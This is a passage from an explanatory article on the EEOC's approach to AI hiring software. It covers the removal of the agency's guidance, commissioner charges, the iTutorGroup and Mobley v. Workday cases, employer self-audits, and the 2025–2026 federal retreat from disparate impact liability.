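- Commissioner charges, which let a commissioner open an investigation without waiting for a worker to complain, and similar investigations under the age and equal pay laws.
- A requirement that employers keep data on everyone their software screens, including people it never shows a job ad, and guidance on when ad targeting breaks the law.
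- A rule making employers record how they respond to accommodation requests, and disability figures in their workforce reports to the EEOC.
- More workshops, and a second commission hearing with a broad range of views.
- Encouragement to vendors and employers to involve vulnerable groups in designing and testing the tools.

The groups wanted a vote because they thought it would make courts more likely to adopt the commission's reading of the law, which would give employers a stronger reason to follow it. On vendors, they pointed out that the EEOC's guidance on employment agencies dated from 1991 and used examples such as newspapers. They also argued that fixing one vendor's tool would be more efficient than pursuing its customers one at a time.

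The phrase "formal guidance or rules" blurred the distinction between guidance and binding rules. That distinction matters under Title VII, where a rule on the substance of hiring tests could only have been interpretive, and so not binding. The request for accommodation records was more practical, because the EEOC could extend its existing record-keeping regulations.

Burrows's answer has to be inferred from what the agency did next. That spring, it set out its view of vendor liability in its *Mobley* brief, which could persuade one court but gave other employers and vendors no general guidance. The agency never held the second hearing or a vote on AI guidance.

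### The documents come down

On January 27, 2025, a week after Trump returned to office, the EEOC took its AI documents off its website. Cullen (2025) reported in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* that the removal followed Trump's order for a review of Biden-era AI policies. The law firm Jackson Lewis told employers that the disability and Title VII documents were gone, along with a fact sheet on wearable devices.

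The agency needed no vote to remove them. It would have needed one to withdraw Burrows's harassment guidance, which the commission had approved.

Cullen found that employment lawyers told their clients to carry on as before. This was sound advice, since deleting an explanation of Title VII doesn't change Title VII, and the video scorer's 0.6 was as much of a problem after the deletion as before. An employer that had followed the 2023 document also lost little legal protection, because the document had probably never given it any. If it had instead relied on an opinion letter approved by a commission vote, it would have kept its Title VII defense for what it did before the letter was withdrawn.

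## Investigations, lawsuits and employers' own audits

Title VII remained in force after the documents were deleted, but someone still has to start a case, and that is the hardest part for the applicants whom the video scorer rejected.

### From a charge to a lawsuit

A case normally begins with a charge, the formal complaint that opens an EEOC investigation. A worker has 180 days to file one under Title VII, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. The EEOC notifies the employer, investigates, and can subpoena records. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law, it must try to settle the matter in confidential talks, and it can sue if those fail. If it closes the file without suing, it gives the worker a right-to-sue letter, and she has 90 days to file her own lawsuit.

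Talks sometimes resolve an investigation. In March 2023, the Los Angeles Times reported, the operator of the job site Dice.com settled an investigation into whether it had let employers post ads that excluded American workers in favor of visa holders. Anyone who read such ads could have complained about them. The operator agreed to reprogram the site to search for phrases such as "H-1Bs Only," which refers to a type of work visa.

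If a program garbles a Vietnamese-born applicant's answers, she sees only a rejection and has no reason to file a charge. The deadline for filing usually runs from the day she was turned down, even if she learns the cause later. To prepare the agency's staff for such cases, Burrows asked all of them in May 2023 to attend training on spotting AI in their enforcement work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2024). But investigators can use that training only after someone has complained.

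A commissioner charge avoids the problem because any one of the five commissioners can sign one, without a vote and without an applicant coming forward. The investigation then proceeds as usual. In September 2021 Sonderling told Bloomberg Law that he was interested in using one to investigate hiring AI, because applicants didn't know that software was judging them. Any person or organization can ask for such a charge, and Sonderling hoped that if he kept talking about the subject, someone would come forward "armed with this information." For the video scorer, that person would need to have seen the 50% and 30% pass rates, and would probably be an employee of the company or the vendor.

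When Burrows discussed the same difficulty at Brookings two years later, she didn't mention commissioner charges. Three months after that, the ACLU and its allies asked her to use them. Title VII forbids the EEOC to make charges public, so it is hard to know whether she or Sonderling ever signed one over a hiring tool.

### The vote on priorities

Burrows got hiring technology onto the agency's list of priorities. The priorities for investigators and lawyers in the EEOC's *Strategic Enforcement Plan 2024–2028* (2024) included the use of software to target job ads, recruit workers and make hiring decisions, as Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes. The ACLU (2023) had backed the draft plan, partly because the EEOC proposed to use charges and lawsuits as well as guidance. Under the plan, a charge that mentioned hiring technology qualified for priority handling, so an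 applicant who knew enough to mention the software would have had a better chance of getting the agency's attention.

The commissioners approved the plan by three votes to two on September 18, 2023, with Sonderling and Lucas voting against it, according to the EEOC's *Commission Votes* (2023). The official record does not include reasons for the votes. The plan covered all of the agency's work, so Sonderling may have objected to something unrelated to software, which would explain why he opposed it despite his interest in a commissioner charge.

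The rest of that month's record is better evidence of his attitude to litigation. The commissioners voted on 21 proposed lawsuits, and Sonderling opposed 13, including eight that Lucas, his fellow Republican, supported. None of the EEOC's brief descriptions mentions hiring software, and one month is a small sample, but he was plainly more reluctant to sue than any of his colleagues.

### A filter for birth dates

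The best-known hiring software case from Burrows's time was against iTutorGroup, an English tutoring company whose online form used birth dates to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The EEOC said the company had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States this way. The agency sued in 2022, and the company settled for $365,000 in August 2023, as TechTarget's *Feds look for AI fingerprints in HR job rejections* reported.

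The case came to light because one applicant applied twice with different birth dates. According to the EEOC's complaint, the company rejected her when she gave her real birth date, then offered her an interview when she submitted the same application with a later one. Applicants assessed by the video scorer can't run such a simple test, because they can't submit the same answers in a different accent.

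Many news reports called this the EEOC's first case about AI discrimination. Seyfarth Shaw objected that comparing a known birth date with a cutoff takes no AI, and Burrows agreed. She told the Brookings audience that it was "not true AI" and that she wasn't sure why the agency had needed to go to court. It was also a case of disparate treatment. Somebody had chosen the two ages, so the EEOC didn't need statistics to show that a neutral program had unequal results, or experts to explain how the program worked. The settlement showed that automating an age limit doesn't make it legal, but it didn't address programs with unequal results that nobody intended.

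### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleges that Workday's software repeatedly rejected him for jobs at companies that used it. Like anyone suing under Title VII, he first had to file a charge with the EEOC. The agency gave him a right-to-sue letter, and he sued Workday himself.

Workday argued that the discrimination laws didn't cover it because it wasn't the one hiring. In April 2024 the EEOC filed its amicus brief, which gave the court three possible grounds for finding that the laws covered a vendor. Workday might be an employment agency, because it screened and referred applicants. It might be an indirect employer, if it controlled people's access to jobs at other companies. Or it might be the employers' agent, if they had delegated part of the hiring decision to it. The agency took no position on whether Mobley's allegations were true. But it wrote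 that if Workday's tools really made hiring decisions on the scale he suggested, it would be "all the more important" that the company follow the law (quoted in TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts*).

Seyfarth called these theories novel. Sonderling voted against the brief, which fits what he told Rocket-Hire, that Congress had left vendors off the list of parties the EEOC can pursue. The agency answered that a vendor can do the work of a party on that list.

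In July 2024 the court rejected the employment agency theory but let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent. The following year it conditionally certified a collective action on age, so other applicants over 40 can be told about the suit and join it. When Seyfarth Shaw published its 2026 review, the two sides were about to start exchanging evidence, so no court had yet decided whether the software discriminates. Mobley's lawyers planned to advertise the case on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Google and X. Most cases never begin because applicants don't suspect the software, and the ads are a partial remedy because some people may learn from them that it screened them.

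### Many warnings, few cases

Critics of the EEOC under Burrows say that little litigation followed its warnings. *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action On AI Bias* (Ottaway, 2025) reports that lawyers knew of no disparate impact suit the agency had ever brought over AI. Bradford Kelley, Sonderling's former chief counsel, said one would hope the EEOC was interested in acting on the subjects it published guidance about, "but they never did anything that we're aware of." Burrows had said at Brookings that the agency had started to bring "those lawsuits" where necessary, but she described only the one against iTutorGroup.

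The criticism is right about the number of cases, but there are decent explanations for why it was low. Rachel See, another former adviser to Sonderling, told Ottaway that these suits are expensive. Both sides may need data scientists, specialists in employment testing and large amounts of hiring data. Burrows also had little time. The Senate confirmed her general counsel, Karla Gilbride, in October 2023, a month after the vote on the enforcement plan, and Trump dismissed both women 15 months later. An investigation of a complicated program could easily take longer than that.

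These explanations are weaker for the two years before the plan, when the agency was already warning the public. A commissioner charge needed neither a majority nor a new plan, and Sonderling could have signed one himself at any time after he raised the idea. Kelley's complaint also fits poorly with the record of his former boss, who voted against most of the lawsuits put to him in September 2023.

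The EEOC filed more than 140 lawsuits in the 2023 fiscal year, about 50% more than the year before, TechTarget reported. Very few involved automation.

### Asking employers to check themselves

Sonderling wanted employers to find problems before an investigator did. Sonderling (2022) argued in *U.S. Commissioner Keith Sonderling* that most employers want to comply but sometimes need guidance and tools. Gurrieri (2024) reported in *EEOC's Sonderling Touts AI, Compliance Work As Successes* that he counted his work on AI and on compliance among his successes when he left the agency.

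In a self-audit, an employer tests whether its own hiring tool disadvantages a protected group. The company with the video scorer would compare pass rates by sex, race and national origin, find the 0.6 ratio, and look for the cause. If it did this during a trial run, it could replace the transcription software before anyone lost out on a job. A lawsuit comes too late to do that. The woman who caught iTutorGroup applied in 2020, and the company settled three years later.

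The obvious objection is that self-audits depend on goodwill. A careful employer will test its software, and a careless one, whose software probably needs it more, won't. New York City's hiring-AI law, which most employers have opted out of complying with, requires them to audit their tools and publish the results. If employers avoid an audit that the law requires, many will presumably skip a voluntary one. (The duty to publish may be what puts them off, and a private audit wouldn't have that drawback.)

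Employers' lawyers also worry that an audit that finds a ratio of 0.6 is a written record that the company knew about the disparity. If the company keeps using the program, a rejected applicant's lawyer will want that record. Law firms therefore offer to direct audits so that attorney-client privilege covers them, as Seyfarth Shaw recommends for pay audits. Privilege protects the lawyers' advice but not the underlying facts, so a court can still order the company to produce the pass rates. A company that wants to show its audit to an investigator as proof of good faith may also have to give up the privilege.

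Sonderling comes closest to replying when he compares two companies under investigation, in which the one that had tested its tool fared better. That is a fair answer for employers that act on what they find, but not for employers that never test. An audit also gives an employer no legal defense, unlike an opinion letter. The Labor Department gives employers an incentive to audit themselves in wage cases, but the EEOC has nothing similar for hiring tools. Under the Labor Department's program, which it revived in July 2025 when Sonderling was deputy secretary, employers that report their own underpayments and pay what they owe can avoid extra damages.

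An employer takes much less legal risk by changing a tool before using it than by canceling the scores of people who have already passed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, unless the city had strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case.

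### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Employers have the most reason to audit themselves when they expect someone to check. Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped checking for disparate impact, which matters a good deal for AI. Even Kelley told Ottaway that anyone who wants to challenge AI probably has to use that theory. Sonderling left the EEOC before the change began. Kelley and See have both commented on the change, but neither was speaking for him.

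On April 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to stop using disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible." Lucas announced in May that the EEOC would comply. According to Seyfarth Shaw, the agency told its field offices on September 15 that they had until the end of the month to close every investigation based only on disparate impact. It had also cut the jobs of many statisticians and labor economists who worked on such cases.

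If a Vietnamese-born applicant had somehow learned about the 0.6 and filed a charge, the EEOC would have closed it and sent her a right-to-sue letter. She would then have had to find a lawyer willing to pay for the investigation the agency had dropped. Seyfarth Shaw doubts that many private lawyers will take on such cases, because they have avoided large hiring cases in the past. Those cases are expensive, and the people harmed are hard to identify.

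A former Amazon delivery driver has challenged the policy. She had filed a charge claiming that strict delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this was harder on women. After the EEOC closed the charge, she sued the agency in October 2025, arguing in *Cross v. EEOC* that the law requires it to investigate such charges.

The administration went further on June 4, 2026, when the EEOC replaced Burrows's enforcement plan, as CUPA-HR's *EEOC Adopts New National Enforcement Plan* reported. The new plan prioritizes intentional discrimination and lists corporate diversity programs as a target, according to DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*. The agency could still bring another case like the one against iTutorGroup, but it would be unlikely to pursue a case over the video scorer.

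Five days later the Justice Department published a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines, including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional. The department reasoned that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race to even them out. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the opinion's objection to "a racial thumb on the scales," a phrase that Justice Antonin Scalia had used in *Ricci*. On this view, disparate impact is legitimate only as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent. This fits software poorly, because the video scorer has no intent to uncover and the company that bought it may have none either.

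The opinion would keep disparate impact claims alive but make them much harder to win:

- The applicant would have to show, from the moment she files suit, that the particular practice caused the gap. She would need to know about the faulty transcription before she could demand any records.
- The employer would only have to show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The company could probably meet that test by pointing out that the program saves its recruiters time.
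- The applicant would have to identify an alternative that works as well and has less impact. Under the statute she can win without one if the employer fails to justify the practice.

The second change is the most important for hiring AI. The statute's stricter test requires an employer to find out whether the scores mean anything, whereas almost any software would pass a test of convenience.

The opinion doesn't bind the courts, but Crowell & Moring expected its arguments to appear in future challenges to disparate impact claims. It also complicates employers' self-audits, because a company has to look at results by race to find out whether a tool has a disparate impact, and the Justice Department is now suspicious of the pressure to do that.

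The Uniform Guidelines will probably be withdrawn. The federal government's personnel office dropped them from its hiring rules as of July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC's own proposal to withdraw them was under White House review in October. The National Law Review found it listed for final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the EEOC had not announced a vote by early December. In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had also relied on disparate impact.

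### Burrows's reply

Burrows answered the Justice Department in her Labor Day article of September 2, 2026. She called its central claim, that the law forces employers to favor some groups, incorrect and unsupported by evidence. She pointed out that the law protects people of every race and both sexes and forbids only unjustified disparate impact. She also rejected the administration's reliance on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent Supreme Court decision about a congressional district that a state deliberately drew by race. She argued that Title VII's rule on disparate impact is neutral between races.

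She is right about what the statute requires, but she dealt less fully with the Justice Department's argument about the pressure on employers. Proving that a test is job-related can be expensive. By the opinion's count, the Uniform Guidelines call for 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. An employer might decide that it is cheaper to adjust its results than to prove that its test is valid, even though the law doesn't require the adjustment. That would be a much better reason to simplify the paperwork than to let employers defend a score merely because it is convenient.

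Burrows's better argument was that AI can produce authoritative-looking results from irrelevant data, and that disparate impact law is one of the few legal incentives for employers and developers to check whether a tool predicts job performance. She conceded that the law is "not a complete answer" to badly designed AI. An employer that buys a useless scoring program loses money, so it already has some reason to check. But it may never find out that the program is useless, because it doesn't see how the people it rejected would have done.
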